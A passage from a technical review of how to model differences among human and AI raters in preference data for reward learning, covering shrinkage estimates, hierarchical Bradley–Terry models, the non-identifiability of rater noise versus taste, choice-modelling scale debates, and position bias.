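At this weight the expected squared error is τ²V/(τ² + V), which is smaller than both V, the error from using the rater's answers alone, and τ², the error from giving everyone the group average. Statisticians call a model in which raters' parameters vary around a common average a random-effects model. Liu and colleagues connect rater differences in RLHF to the older literature on these models.

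Since V is usually proportional to 1/n for a rater with n answers, ω rises automatically as answers accumulate. Raj provides realistic numbers from PRISM, whose participants rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Participants' average generosity varied with τ² = 115.7, a standard deviation of about 11 points. Individual ratings scattered around the fitted values with a standard deviation of 23.5 points, so V is about 552/n. Here is the calculation for two raters whose raw offsets are both +20 points:

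| | 6 ratings | 60 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling variance V | 92 | 9.2 |
| Weight ω | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Shrunk offset | +11.1 | +18.5 |
| Typical error of the raw estimate | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| Typical error of the shrunk estimate | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Typical error of the group average | 10.8 | 10.8 |

Pulling the estimates toward the group average removes nearly half of the apparent generosity of the rater with 6 ratings, but the rater with 60 keeps almost all of it. A rater's own data and the group average count equally at about five ratings.

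Comparisons contain less information. When a rater chooses each option about half the time, the log-odds estimated from n comparisons have a variance of about 4/n. If raters' preferences for length have a standard deviation of half a unit, ω is about 0.27 after 6 comparisons of a long answer with a short one, and 0.79 after 60.

The formula minimises the average error over all raters, but it doesn't help every rater. If a PRISM participant is 40 points more generous than average and gives 6 ratings, the formula will on average estimate the difference at about 22 points. Shrinkage biases the estimates most for people with unusual views and few ratings. In Raj's data it helped 72% of raters and hurt 28%, and Raj recommends checking its effect on minority raters when extreme views matter to a decision.

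### Combining clinicians' answers

Penalising large parameters also shrinks them. Minimising (d − δ)²/(2V) + λδ² gives δ = d/(1 + 2λV), the same formula as before with τ² = 1/(2λ). Choosing λ is therefore equivalent to assuming how much raters differ.

Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, used such penalties in a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model of psychiatrists' judgments. Their mental-health dataset, MENTAT, includes 57 questions about triage and documentation that have several defensible answers. Eight clinicians produced 657 annotations, in each of which one clinician rated a question's five possible answers from 0 to 100. The team treated the higher-rated answer in each pair as preferred and discarded ties. A strict clinician and a lenient one therefore contribute the same comparisons if they rank the answers the same way.

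In the notation used here, the model is

P(clinician k prefers i to j) = σ(b_k + β_k(u_i − u_j)),

where the utilities for each question sum to zero. The fit minimises the negative log-likelihood plus λ₀b_k² and λ₁(1 − β_k)² for each clinician, which pulls b_k toward 0 and β_k toward 1. Lamparth and colleagues also keep b_k between −3 and 3 and β_k between 0.5 and 2, so that the fit cannot use an extreme parameter to explain contradictory answers. They report that removing these bounds makes little difference.

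The offset b_k adds the same amount to the log-odds whichever two answers are involved, so it behaves like a presentation effect rather than a difference in utility. All eight clinicians share the utilities u_i, so the model has no parameter for the view of a psychiatrist who favors hospital admission more than the others do. That view will look like inconsistency or shift the shared utilities.

The meaning of b_k also depends on which answer each recorded pair lists first. If the preferred answer always came first, a positive b_k would improve the fit for any rater, which could explain why all eight fitted values are positive. Lamparth and colleagues instead interpret the positive values as a tendency to prefer one answer over all the rest.

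The team believes that most differences between clinicians are legitimate, because some experts apply stricter criteria than others. But the final labels use only the shared utilities, and the clinicians' individual parameters help remove noise from those labels. One of the experts then identified answers that were objectively wrong, such as incorrect billing codes, and the team set their probability to zero. As a check, the team looked at where each model ranked the answer that the question's writer had considered best. The hierarchical model always ranked it in the top three, whereas the plain Bradley–Terry model ranked at least one of these answers last.

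### Slopes and offsets for 1,394 people

PEBS, Raj's method, applies shrinkage to ratings, where a constant offset is identified. It starts with a reward model that Raj trained on comparisons pooled from PRISM's human participants. For each participant k, it then fits a straight line from the reward model's output r to that person's ratings:

rating = a_k r + c_k + error.

The offset c_k measures how generously the person rates. The slope a_k measures how many points their rating rises for each unit of reward, so people who use only the middle of the scale have small slopes.

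Raj fitted these lines by least squares for the 1,394 participants who had at least six ratings. To estimate τ² for the slopes, he took the variance of the fitted slopes across participants and subtracted their average sampling variance, because noise alone makes fitted slopes vary. If the result is negative, the method sets τ² to zero and everyone gets the average slope. He used the same procedure for the offsets. He shrank the slopes and offsets separately because they are almost uncorrelated across participants (correlation 0.09).

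He tested the predictions on ratings left out of the fit, using five-fold cross-validation:

| Method | Error, in points on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Reward model without calibration | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line per person, unshrunk | 23.73 |
| A separate line per person, shrunk | 23.33 |

Shrunk lines for each person lower the root mean square error by 8.58% (95% interval 7.59% to 9.42%) compared with one line for everyone. Most of that improvement comes from fitting a line per person, since the unshrunk lines already lower the error by 7.02%. The shrunk line was better than the unshrunk one for 77% of participants.

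Shrinkage helps more when a person has given few ratings. Unshrunk lines match the common line only once a person has given about 20 ratings, while shrunk lines beat it from 5. At around 3 ratings, shrunk lines do worse than the common line. In the derivation above, the best weight never does worse than the common line on average, so the problem probably comes from estimating the variances and fitting a line to so few points.

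The gain also depends on which ratings are held out for testing. It falls to 7.55% when the method predicts each person's later ratings from earlier ones, and to 5.88% when it predicts the ratings for an entire conversation it has not seen. The 5.88% figure seems the most relevant to new conversations. On PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful content was, the gain was 9.66%.

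Two analyses suggest that a person's background is a poor substitute for their missing ratings. Raj compared the fitted slopes and offsets with age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English. Only the relationship between gender and the offset survived a correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variance. In a separate analysis of PRISM and PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues could not predict people's inconsistency from their characteristics either.

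#### The share due to offsets

Raj also shrank each component on its own. These are the reductions in error on PRISM, compared with one line for everyone:

| Personal parameters | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Slopes only | 0.74% |
| Offsets only | 7.46% |
| Both | 8.58% |

Offsets alone account for 87% of the full gain. They help even if the reward scores are shuffled so that they carry no information about the responses, because knowing that someone gives high ratings helps predict their rating of any response. Offsets cancel when a rater compares two responses, so a dataset of comparisons would not show most of the individual variation that PEBS captures on PRISM.

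The pattern is not universal. On PluriHarms, personal slopes alone and personal offsets alone both made predictions worse, and only the combination helped.

Raj derived a formula that predicts the gain using the variances and the number of ratings per person. For PRISM it predicts 8.43%, very close to the observed value. For MultiPref, where people gave preferences on a five-point scale, it predicts 17.96%, but the observed gain was only 0.47%. Raj attributes the failure to the formula's assumption that errors are normally distributed. Good results on 0–100 ratings may therefore not carry over to preference judgments.

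#### Why pair accuracy cannot change

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the predicted favorite is the one the rater preferred. It was 68.34% with one line for everyone and 68.34% with shrunk personal lines. This has to be so whenever the slopes are positive. For two responses with rewards r_A and r_B, the difference between their predicted ratings is

(a_k r_A + c_k) − (a_k r_B + c_k) = a_k(r_A − r_B).

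The offset cancels in the difference, and a positive slope does not change its sign, so every participant with a positive slope gets the same predicted ordering. Only one of the 1,394 shrunk slopes was negative, and it did not affect the measured accuracy.

PEBS can still change how confident a prediction is. On held-out comparisons, the average negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes, fell by 5.7%. It hardly changed for the typical pair, and most of the gain came from a minority of participants. Raj notes that these people had unusual offsets, but offsets cancel within a pair, so the gain must come from the slopes.

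The decided rater shows the limit of this approach. A positive slope keeps the shared order of A, B, C, and a negative slope reverses it to C, B, A, so no slope can produce A, C, B. To predict different choices for different people, a model needs offsets that vary between responses.

### Personal tastes in held-out comparisons

Models with shared taste dimensions can change which option a rater is predicted to prefer, so comparisons are a fair test of them. To isolate individual differences, Eldagla and colleagues modelled each user's weights as the sum of a population term and a personal deviation, and penalised both in the fit. They then set all the deviations to zero and measured how much accuracy fell.

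Including personal utility terms for each rater hardly changed held-out accuracy. For 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the change was −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. The terms still gave no benefit when the penalty on the deviations was removed, or when the test was restricted to people with at least 250 comparisons. They did not help on PRISM either.

Modeling individual deviations did not help with new users either. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared parts of the model to 140 people and estimated only the deviations for another 60. With five comparisons per person, the deviations fitted noise and reduced accuracy by 1.2 points. The difference shrank to zero with more comparisons.

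A null result like this could also come from a method that cannot detect personal tastes. To check, the team took the real PRISM responses and planted two groups of users with opposite preferences along one direction. Held-out accuracy rose from 54% without the planted signal to about 83% with it, so the method would have detected strong, opposed tastes with the same amount of data. It could still have missed weaker tastes, or tastes that the underlying reward model does not represent well.

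They also found an error behind some of LoRe's published results. The released code stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected one as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation alone. After they fixed this, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from. On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe overfit severely, reaching 99.5% accuracy on its training data but only 61% on held-out comparisons.

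Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, argue that earlier methods estimate each user's weights in isolation and ignore the uncertainty in those estimates. They represent a user's tastes as a probability distribution that narrows as comparisons accumulate. Their training objective pulls this distribution toward several learned centers, whereas ordinary shrinkage pulls estimates toward only the group average. When a user's weights are spread over dimensions that rank a pair differently, the model makes a less confident prediction.

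This method predicted choices better than LoRe, other personalised models and an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on three datasets, including PRISM. Unlike setting the deviations to zero, this comparison doesn't isolate what personalisation contributes, because the models differ in more than their personal weights.

The improvement that Movva and colleagues obtained from personal weights is harder to reconcile with the null result, because it also comes from Community Alignment. The form of the offset may explain the difference. Movva and colleagues put personal weights on features they had identified as subjective, whereas Eldagla and colleagues learned eight directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, which makes it much easier to fit noise.

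## When the two kinds of parameter cannot be told apart

A model that gives each rater a free β_k as well as free offsets has more parameters than comparisons can determine. A noisy rater with strong preferences may then choose with exactly the same probabilities as a steady rater with weak ones.

### The exact trade-off

Write v_ki for rater k's own utility for option i, so that v_ki = u_i + δ_ki. Without a presentation effect, the log-odds that rater k picks i over j are

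β_k(v_ki − v_kj).

Now double β_k and halve all of this rater's utilities. The log-odds become

2β_k(v_ki/2 − v_kj/2) = β_k(v_ki − v_kj),

so every choice probability stays the same, for every pair and any number of options. The same works for any multiplier c other than zero, if we replace β_k by cβ_k and v_ki by v_ki/c. The shared utilities don't have to change, because the offsets can make the whole adjustment:

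δ′_ki = (u_i + δ_ki)/c − u_i.

The converse follows from the argument used earlier for shared utilities. If two descriptions of rater k both have a non-zero β and predict the same probability on every pair, their utilities differ only by a multiplier and an added constant. Even unlimited comparisons determine only the differences between rater k's scores, S_ki − S_kj.

The careless rater has β = 0.4 and the shared utilities 1, 0 and −1, which give scores of 0.4, 0 and −0.4. A rater with β = 1 and utilities of 0.4, 0 and −0.4 has the same scores. In the first description, the rater has ordinary tastes and judges carelessly. In the second, the rater judges with ordinary care but thinks A, B and C are almost equally good. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so asking the same questions again cannot show which is correct.

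The problem also arises outside pairwise comparisons. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes it for players in competitive games, where multiplying rewards and noise temperature by the same number leaves the predicted behavior unchanged. Assuming the wrong temperature therefore systematically distorts the scale of the estimated rewards. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimating a person's rationality coefficient requires a calibration reward function, meaning rewards the researcher already knows. If all raters have the same utilities, comparisons at least determine the ratios between their coefficients. With free offsets, each rater has a separate multiplier c, so comparisons no longer determine those ratios either.

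### What comparisons still determine

If β_k is positive, the scores give the rater's ranking of the options. They also give the ratios between gaps in utility, because β_k cancels:

(S_kA − S_kB)/(S_kA − S_kC) = (v_kA − v_kB)/(v_kA − v_kC).

For the decided rater, whose scores are 6, 0 and 4, this ratio is 6/2, so the gap between A and B matters three times as much as the gap between A and C, whatever β is. But we can't conclude that the decided rater cares more about the gap between A and B than the careless rater does, because that would compare the utilities of two people whose multipliers are unknown.

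Economists use these ratios. A traveler's willingness to pay for a faster trip is their sensitivity to time divided by their sensitivity to cost, so noise cancels out. Suppose an extra pound on the fare lowers the log-odds of choosing a route by 0.2 for a student and 0.1 for a lawyer, and an extra minute lowers them by 0.1 for both. The student would pay 50p to save a minute, and the lawyer would pay £1.

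The reason the lawyer would pay more is less clear. The lawyer may be as consistent as the student but care half as much about money. Alternatively, the lawyer may care equally about money and twice as much about time, but have half the student's β. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) compares two models of income that differ in this way. The two models imply the same willingness to pay at the same parameter values, and we can distinguish them only by assuming that noise does not vary with income.

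Even the ratios can be recovered only if a rater has the same β_k for all pairs. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives β a separate value for each pair, because some differences are harder to notice than others. A hurried reader may miss a subtle factual error that matters a lot. Xing proves that with separate values of β, any utilities that rank the more often chosen option higher in each pair fit the data perfectly, so only the direction of each preference can be recovered. If each pair can also have its own default bias toward one option, any utilities will fit.

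The assumption of a single β_k can be partially checked. If a rater has a fixed score for each option and a single β_k, the log-odds around any loop of options must add up to zero. For the decided rater, they do: A over B gives 6, B over C gives −4 and C over A gives −2. Xing applied this check to human votes from Chatbot Arena and found a cyclic component too large to be explained by sampling noise, although those votes pool many people.

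### From three options on

With K raters and N options, each rater has N − 1 independent score differences, so even perfect data would determine only K(N − 1) numbers. The model with both kinds of parameter has N shared utilities, KN offsets and K coefficients, which is N + 2K more parameters than the data could determine. For two raters and three options, the model has eleven parameters, but the data would determine only four numbers.

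The model that varies only β_k is much smaller. It has N − 1 differences between utilities and K coefficients, minus one for the common scale. The data therefore contain

K(N − 1) − (N + K − 2) = (K − 1)(N − 2)

numbers that this model does not fit automatically. Each one is a restriction that the data could contradict.

Choices between only two options can't separate a rater's rationality coefficient β from the gap in utility between the options. Suppose the log-odds of choosing A over B are 0.4 for the careless rater and 6 for the decided rater. The decided rater could have a β fifteen times as high, or a utility gap fifteen times as large. Repeating the comparison would measure the log-odds more precisely, but it wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

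A third option makes a test possible. If only β_k varies, then S_ki − S_kj = β_k(u_i − u_j), and one rater's log-odds must be proportional to another's across all pairs. The two raters of the running example clearly fail this test:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless rater's log-odds | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Decided rater's log-odds | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Ratio | 15 | −10 | 2.5 |

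To test proportionality on real data, one fits a model with free scores for each rater and a model in which only β_k varies between raters. One then compares twice the difference in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution that has (K − 1)(N − 2) degrees of freedom, which is 56 for eight raters and ten options. For these two raters, about forty answers per pair from each would give roughly an 80% chance of rejecting proportionality at the 5% level.

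Rejecting proportionality shows that the raters' tastes differ, but not whose tastes are unusual or which option is responsible. The table is equally compatible with the careless rater being the exception and the rest of the population agreeing with the decided rater. If the data look proportional, the raters may differ only in noise, or they may differ in how much they care, as in the two descriptions of the careless rater, where every gap in utility shrinks by the same factor. The test can therefore refute, but never establish, the claim that raters differ only in noise.

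Yu and colleagues find a matching limit for panels of judges. In their model, with K judges and N options, the disagreement that remains after accounting for sensitivity has at most min(K − 1, N − 2) independent dimensions, which is zero when there are only two options.

### Three readings of the decided rater

Suppose that data from many other raters have fixed the shared utilities of A, B and C at 1, 0 and −1. To split the decided rater's scores into a β and an offset, we still need to assume that the utility gap between two of the options is the same for this rater as for everyone else. Dividing the rater's score gap for that pair by the shared utility gap gives β, and we assign any remaining difference to the third option as its offset.

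| Gap assumed to be shared | Score gap | Shared gap | β | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2 | 2 | 1 | −5 on B |
| A and B | 6 | 1 | 6 | +1.67 on C |
| B and C | −4 | 1 | −4 | −2.5 on A |

All three rows predict exactly the same choices, but they describe different raters. The first describes a rater of ordinary consistency who strongly dislikes the long-winded B. The second describes an extremely consistent rater who likes C somewhat more than other people do. The third describes an adversary, who usually picks whichever option has the lower utility.

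*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* requires β to be positive, which rules out an adversarial judge. This constraint is usually sensible, but the comparisons alone do not rule out such a judge. Yu and colleagues allow negative values and interpret them as a judge who opposes the consensus and may be malicious.

This problem also occurs in psychological and educational testing. A question shows differential item functioning if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. To compare the groups' abilities, testers rely on anchor items, which are questions they assume work the same way for everyone.

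Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give an example of a wrongly chosen anchor. Three of five questions are fair to both groups, while the fourth and fifth favor the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 in log-odds. If a tester picks the fifth question as the anchor, the second group's estimated average ability rises by 0.8. The fifth question then looks fair, the three fair questions look biased against that group by 0.8, and the fourth looks biased against it by 0.2. The original and shifted values predict identical answers. In both, the fifth question favors the second group by 0.2 more than the fourth does, because the shift changes both questions' values by the same amount.

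In this simple model, one anchor question is enough, because the only unknown is how far to shift one group's abilities. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) states that, with at least three questions and unlimited data from both groups, this shift is the only ambiguity in its model. When raters compare options, the unknown is a scale, so the anchor has to be the gap in utility between two options.

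Researchers without a trusted anchor often assume that most questions are fair and choose the shift that makes the total bias smallest. In Wallin and Huang's example, this recovers the right answer because three of the five biases are zero, which makes zero the median. If most of the questions had been biased, the rule could have chosen the wrong shift. Counting offsets does not help with the decided rater, since each of the three readings has exactly one. With ten options, nine of them in the usual proportions, a reading with a single offset would be much simpler than the alternatives, but preferring it would still mean assuming that unusual tastes are rare.

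### Scale and taste in choice modelling

Economists and marketing researchers have argued for years about whether they can separate the noise in consumers' choices from their tastes. They call β_k the scale. They seldom have enough answers to estimate each person's parameters, so they usually estimate how the parameters vary across a population. A mixed logit model does this for tastes by assigning a probability distribution to the weights that people place on features such as price.

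Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2010, added a separate distribution for scale. In the notation used here, the weight of feature f in person k's log-odds is

θ_kf = β_k a_f + [γ + (1 − γ)β_k] e_kf.

Here a_f is the average weight, and e_kf is the person's deviation from it, which usually follows a normal distribution. The coefficient β_k follows a lognormal distribution with mean 1, so it is always positive. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much personal deviations also grow with β_k. At γ = 0 the formula becomes β_k(a_f + e_kf), so β_k multiplies both the average weight and the person's deviation, as in the general equation for a rater.

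*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* reports results from ten surveys in which people chose between medical tests, mobile phones, pizza deliveries, holidays or charge cards. Models with varying scale beat ordinary mixed logit in all ten, according to two criteria that penalise extra parameters. The paper's full model did best in seven surveys, and a simpler model that varied scale and people's general leaning toward particular alternatives did best in the other three.

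The new model described people at the extremes better than mixed logit did. In one pizza survey, 24 of 328 people took the fresher pizza whenever freshness differed, 27 always took the cheaper one, and others chose almost at random. The new model predicted that if one of two identical delivery services raised its price by $4 and switched to fresh ingredients, 8% of people would almost certainly choose it and 5% would almost certainly refuse it. Mixed logit predicted hardly anyone at either extreme.

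#### The objection

*Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (Hess and Rose, 2012) argues that the model can't separate scale from taste, because only their product affects choices. Many researchers had taken the model's better fit as evidence that it can. But multiplying a normal distribution by a lognormal one gives a more flexible distribution, with longer tails and room for skew, so the better fit may show only that the taste weights were not normally distributed.

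One test used 17,020 choices that 2,197 people in Denmark made between two routes with different travel times and costs. When tastes were normally distributed, adding a random scale raised the log-likelihood by about 300 points. When both tastes and scale were lognormal, adding scale did not change the shape of the distribution, because the product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal.

| Tastes for time and cost | Random scale | Log-likelihood |
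|---|---|---|
| Independent | no | −9,462.8 |
| Independent | yes | −9,326.5 |
| Correlated | no | −9,326.7 |
| Correlated | yes | −9,323.9 |

Letting scale vary improves the fit by 136 points if the model assumes that tastes for time and cost are independent. Letting the tastes be correlated, with scale fixed, improves it by the same amount. The last three rows are equivalent models, and Hess and Rose attribute the small differences between them to simulation error.

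The algebra is short. Let σ² be the variance of log β_k, and let a_k,time and a_k,cost be the sizes of person k's tastes for time and cost. If scale is independent of taste, then

Var(log θ_time) = Var(log a_time) + σ²,

Var(log θ_cost) = Var(log a_cost) + σ²,

Cov(log θ_time, log θ_cost) = Cov(log a_time, log a_cost) + σ².

The data determine the three quantities on the left, but the right-hand sides contain four unknowns. Lowering σ² by some amount and adding the same amount to the variances and covariance of the tastes leaves the left-hand sides unchanged. This is why the estimated spread of log β_k was 1.86 in the second row but 0.12, indistinguishable from zero, in the fourth.

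*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) gives an example from appliance shopping. Suppose the estimated correlation between the weights buyers place on rebates and on cheap financing is 0.3. Some buyers like any financial incentive, which makes the correlation positive. Others want rebates because they dislike borrowing, which lowers it. Buyers also differ in scale, which raises or lowers both weights together. The estimate of 0.3 combines all three effects, and no calculation can separate them.

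Most applications of Fiebig and colleagues' model assume that people's tastes for different features are independent, apart from scale. With ten features there are 45 correlations between weights, and the model has only one parameter to represent them all. It will therefore treat any correlation that makes weights rise and fall together as variation in scale. If the model lets tastes correlate freely, only the assumed shapes of the distributions separate scale from tastes. With lognormal scale and normal tastes, the scale parameter captures whatever variation looks more lognormal than normal.

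Fiebig and colleagues partly anticipated this. They wrote that varying scale is "observationally equivalent" to varying all of a person's weights in proportion, and that it is a misconception to call the two fundamentally different. They also tested their method on 80 simulated datasets with varying tastes, and by using one criterion they correctly determined whether scale also varied in 68 of them. But the simulated tastes were normally distributed and the simulated scales lognormally distributed, as the method assumed, so these tests do not show what happens when those assumptions are wrong.

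I find the objection convincing as a point about interpretation, but it does not affect the better predictions for people at the extremes. A reward model built only to predict choices can use the more flexible distribution, though its estimates of β_k are not evidence that particular people were careless.

Assuming independence does not avoid the issue. Hess shows that the implications of this assumption depend on how one writes the model. If sensitivity to cost is independent of willingness to pay, then people who care more about cost also tend to care more about time. If sensitivity to cost is independent of sensitivity to time, then people who care more about cost have a lower willingness to pay for time. For raters, assuming that β_k is unrelated to tastes is also a substantive claim, and its meaning depends on which quantities one counts as tastes.

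#### Exceptions

Hess and Rose exempt three kinds of model from their objection. The first ties scale to something the researcher has measured, such as a respondent's characteristics or the difficulty of a question. The second uses a separate measurement, such as one of how engaged people were with a survey, to help determine scale. The third makes utility a non-linear function of the taste parameters, so that a change in scale no longer looks like a change in taste, though they say researchers almost never do this.

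Measured characteristics such as age are of limited help in separating scale from weights. Hess and Train note that when a model with random scale also makes scale depend on age, the coefficient on age still picks up any other differences in people's weights that are related to age.

Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated two groups, one with real preferences and one that chose at random. They found that an analyst who lets the scale, β, differ between the groups could wrongly conclude that both have the same preferences. This can happen because any utilities multiplied by a β close to zero predict nearly random choices, so the random group's answers fit the other group's preferences as well as any others. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting each group's preferences after multiplying by its scale, which makes it obvious when a group has no detectable preferences.

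### What a prior or penalty adds

Software still has to return a single answer, so modellers add a rule to choose among the equivalent ones. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires a person's weights on different rewards to be non-negative and add up to one, so that the remaining scale sets the noise temperature. Suppose one rater's scores rise by 3 for each unit of accuracy and by 1 for each unit of brevity, while another's rise by 3 for each unit of accuracy and don't depend on brevity. The rule gives the first rater a β of 4 and the second a β of 3. The second rater therefore appears noisier, even though the two respond equally to accuracy and differ only in that the second doesn't care about brevity.

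Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their split between sensitivity and disagreement is "not identified by the likelihood alone". They define the consensus as the average of the judges' scores, make the sensitivities average 1, and require the remaining disagreement to be uncorrelated with the consensus. For a panel of the careless rater and the decided rater, these constraints give sensitivities of 0.11 and 1.89. The consensus ranking is A, C, B, because the decided rater's larger scores dominate the average.

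Penalties work in the same way, though less visibly. Suppose we know both raters' scores exactly, hold the shared utilities at 1, 0 and −1, require β to be positive, and choose the solution with the smallest penalty. The answer depends on what we penalise:

| Rule | Careless rater's β | Decided rater's β |
|---|---|---|
| Fix β at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest sum of squared offsets | 0.4 | 9.3 |
| Smallest sum of absolute offsets | 0.4 | 6 |
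| Smallest sum of squared offsets plus (log β)² | 0.63 | 3.2 |

Every row predicts the same choices. Penalising only the offsets attributes the careless rater's behaviour entirely to noise, while fixing β attributes it entirely to weak preferences. The last rule divides it between the two according to the relative weight of the penalties. More answers make shrinkage toward a group average unnecessary, but they never remove the need for a rule to split the scores.

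A Bayesian prior has the same limitation. Once we know the scores, the data contain no further information about how to split them, so

P(β_k | scores, data) = P(β_k | scores),

and the right-hand side comes from the prior alone. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) sums up the general result with the phrase "there is no Bayesian free lunch". Xing draws the same conclusion for reward learning and adds that neither a larger neural network nor more comparisons of the same kind would help. A completely flat prior on log β_k makes matters worse, because the probabilities for β_k would not add up to one and the calculation would have no valid answer.

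It can be easy to miss that the data cannot separate β_k from the rater's utility parameters, because the estimate of β_k usually does change when data arrive. If the prior assumes that most people's tastes are close to the shared ones, then small scores make a low β_k more probable. The resulting estimate may have a narrow interval and look as if the data determined it. Refitting the model with a different prior is a simple check. If the estimate of β_k changes while the predicted choices stay the same, it depended on the prior.

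Florens and Simoni (2021) show in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* that a prior can sometimes identify a parameter that the likelihood alone cannot. For raters, such a prior would have to link noise to something the comparisons do determine, for example by assuming that tastes follow a normal distribution across the population. Fiebig and colleagues' model uses the same kind of assumption to separate scale from taste. If the assumption is wrong, more data will make the estimate of β_k more precise without making it more accurate.

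## How tastes and biases get read as low rationality

With three or more options and enough answers from each rater, unusual tastes leave a pattern that noise alone can't produce. But fitting a model that has no parameter for those tastes can still count them as noise. Statisticians call this misspecification. The model omits something that affects the answers, and its other parameters shift to compensate.

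### The decided rater with one parameter

Suppose other raters have already fixed the shared utilities of A, B and C at 1, 0 and −1, and the decided rater answers each pair equally often. The model predicts that this rater picks the better option of a pair with probability σ(βd), where d is the gap in shared utility. The gap is 1 for A and B, 1 for B and C, and 2 for A and C. Let p be the rater's true probability of picking the better option. The likelihood is highest where its derivative is zero:

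Σ d[p − σ(βd)] = 0.

The decided rater's true probabilities are 0.998, 0.018 and 0.881, so

0.998 + 0.018 + 2(0.881) = 2σ(β) + 2σ(2β),

which gives the β of about 0.56 mentioned earlier. The fitted model makes these predictions:

| | True probability | Predicted with β = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A to B | 99.8% | 64% |
| Prefers B to C | 1.8% | 64% |
| Prefers A to C | 88% | 75% |

The first two predictions are equal because the gaps are equal. Across those two pairs, the rater picks the better option 50.8% of the time on average, which on its own would suggest a β of 0.03. The choices between A and C would suggest a β of 1, and 0.56 is a compromise between the two values.

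Being more consistent would barely raise this rater's β. Someone who always chose A over C and C over B would get a β of 0.76. The rater's answers affect the fit only through the sum on the left-hand side, so the model can't distinguish this consistent rater from a noisy rater with ordinary tastes and the same sum.

The poor fit shows up in the log loss (the average negative log-likelihood), which is 0.62 for the fitted model, 0.69 for coin-flipping and 0.16 for a model that uses the rater's own scores. But we would also expect a log loss of 0.62 from a noisy rater, so a high value isn't enough to identify the mistake.

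### Raters who follow position

A rater who always picks the answer on the left is completely predictable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that AI judges can be almost perfectly consistent when they repeat a judgment (above 0.95 on its reliability measure) and still have a severe position bias. A model without a term for presentation effects has to treat these consistent judges as noisy.

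Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, noticed this problem in Crowd-BT, the model of flipped answers. They point out that it treats position-biased workers as random, with η_k near 0.5, and so learns nothing from their answers. Their alternative, factorBT, assumes that rater k judges on quality with probability q_k and otherwise reacts to irrelevant features of the display:

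P(rater k picks i over j) = q_k σ(u_i − u_j) + (1 − q_k) σ(r_k · x).

Here x lists the features, such as which option is on the left, and r_k lists the strength of the rater's reaction to each.

A short calculation shows why Crowd-BT misses these workers. Suppose position is the only feature and each pair appears equally often in both orders. The reactions to the two orders, σ(r_k) and σ(−r_k), add up to 1, so the average probability is

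q_k σ(u_i − u_j) + (1 − q_k)/2.

This is the Crowd-BT formula with η_k = (1 + q_k)/2. A worker who always chooses by position has q_k = 0, so η_k = 0.5.

Bugakova and colleagues tested factorBT on the human judgments of reading difficulty that Chen and colleagues had used. They gradually added simulated workers who always chose the first passage, until there were as many simulated workers as real ones. Only factorBT's accuracy remained stable. It was also the most accurate method before they added any simulated workers, which suggests that some of the real workers had a position bias.

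They also asked workers on Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform owned by the search company Yandex, to compare pages of search results. One dataset compared Google's first page with Yandex's fifth, so Google should have won easily, but some workers recognized the design and favored Yandex. When the team added workers who always chose the left page, factorBT was the only stable method, although plain Bradley–Terry also kept Google ahead. In a second dataset, half of the added workers favored the left page and half favored Yandex. Both factorBT and Crowd-BT identified the better system, but Crowd-BT looked more stable even though it models no biases, which the researchers could not explain.

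Their simulation is less informative. The estimated scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones, which would normally mean that about 87% of pairs were in the right order. But the reported ranking accuracy is 0.51, so either the correlation or the accuracy is probably wrong.

### The attenuation factor

In factorBT, position completely decides some answers and has no influence on the rest. The general equation for a rater instead adds b_k to the log-odds of every answer, so a large gap in quality can outweigh position. Liu and colleagues took this second approach in OSCAR, a model of AI judges published in September 2026, and calculated how much a fitted β_k falls when a model leaves out b_k.

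Take one judge and a response whose shared utility is higher than its competitor's by x. The judge picks this response with probability σ(βx + b) when it appears first and σ(βx − b) when it appears second. If both orders are equally common, the average is

m(x) = ½[σ(βx + b) + σ(βx − b)].

A model without a presentation effect has to fit this averaged curve. When the responses are equally good, m(0) = ½, so the preference for the first position has cancelled out. But the curve is flatter than σ(βx). To measure how much flatter, we need the slope of its log-odds:

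slope = m′(x) / [m(x)(1 − m(x))].

At x = 0 the denominator is ¼. The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), which has the same value at b and −b, so the numerator is βσ(b)(1 − σ(b)).

Now let D be the judge's net preference for the first position, meaning the probability of picking the first of two equally good responses minus the probability of picking the second. Then σ(b) = (1 + D)/2, and the numerator becomes β(1 − D²)/4. Dividing by ¼ gives

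slope at x = 0: β(1 − D²).

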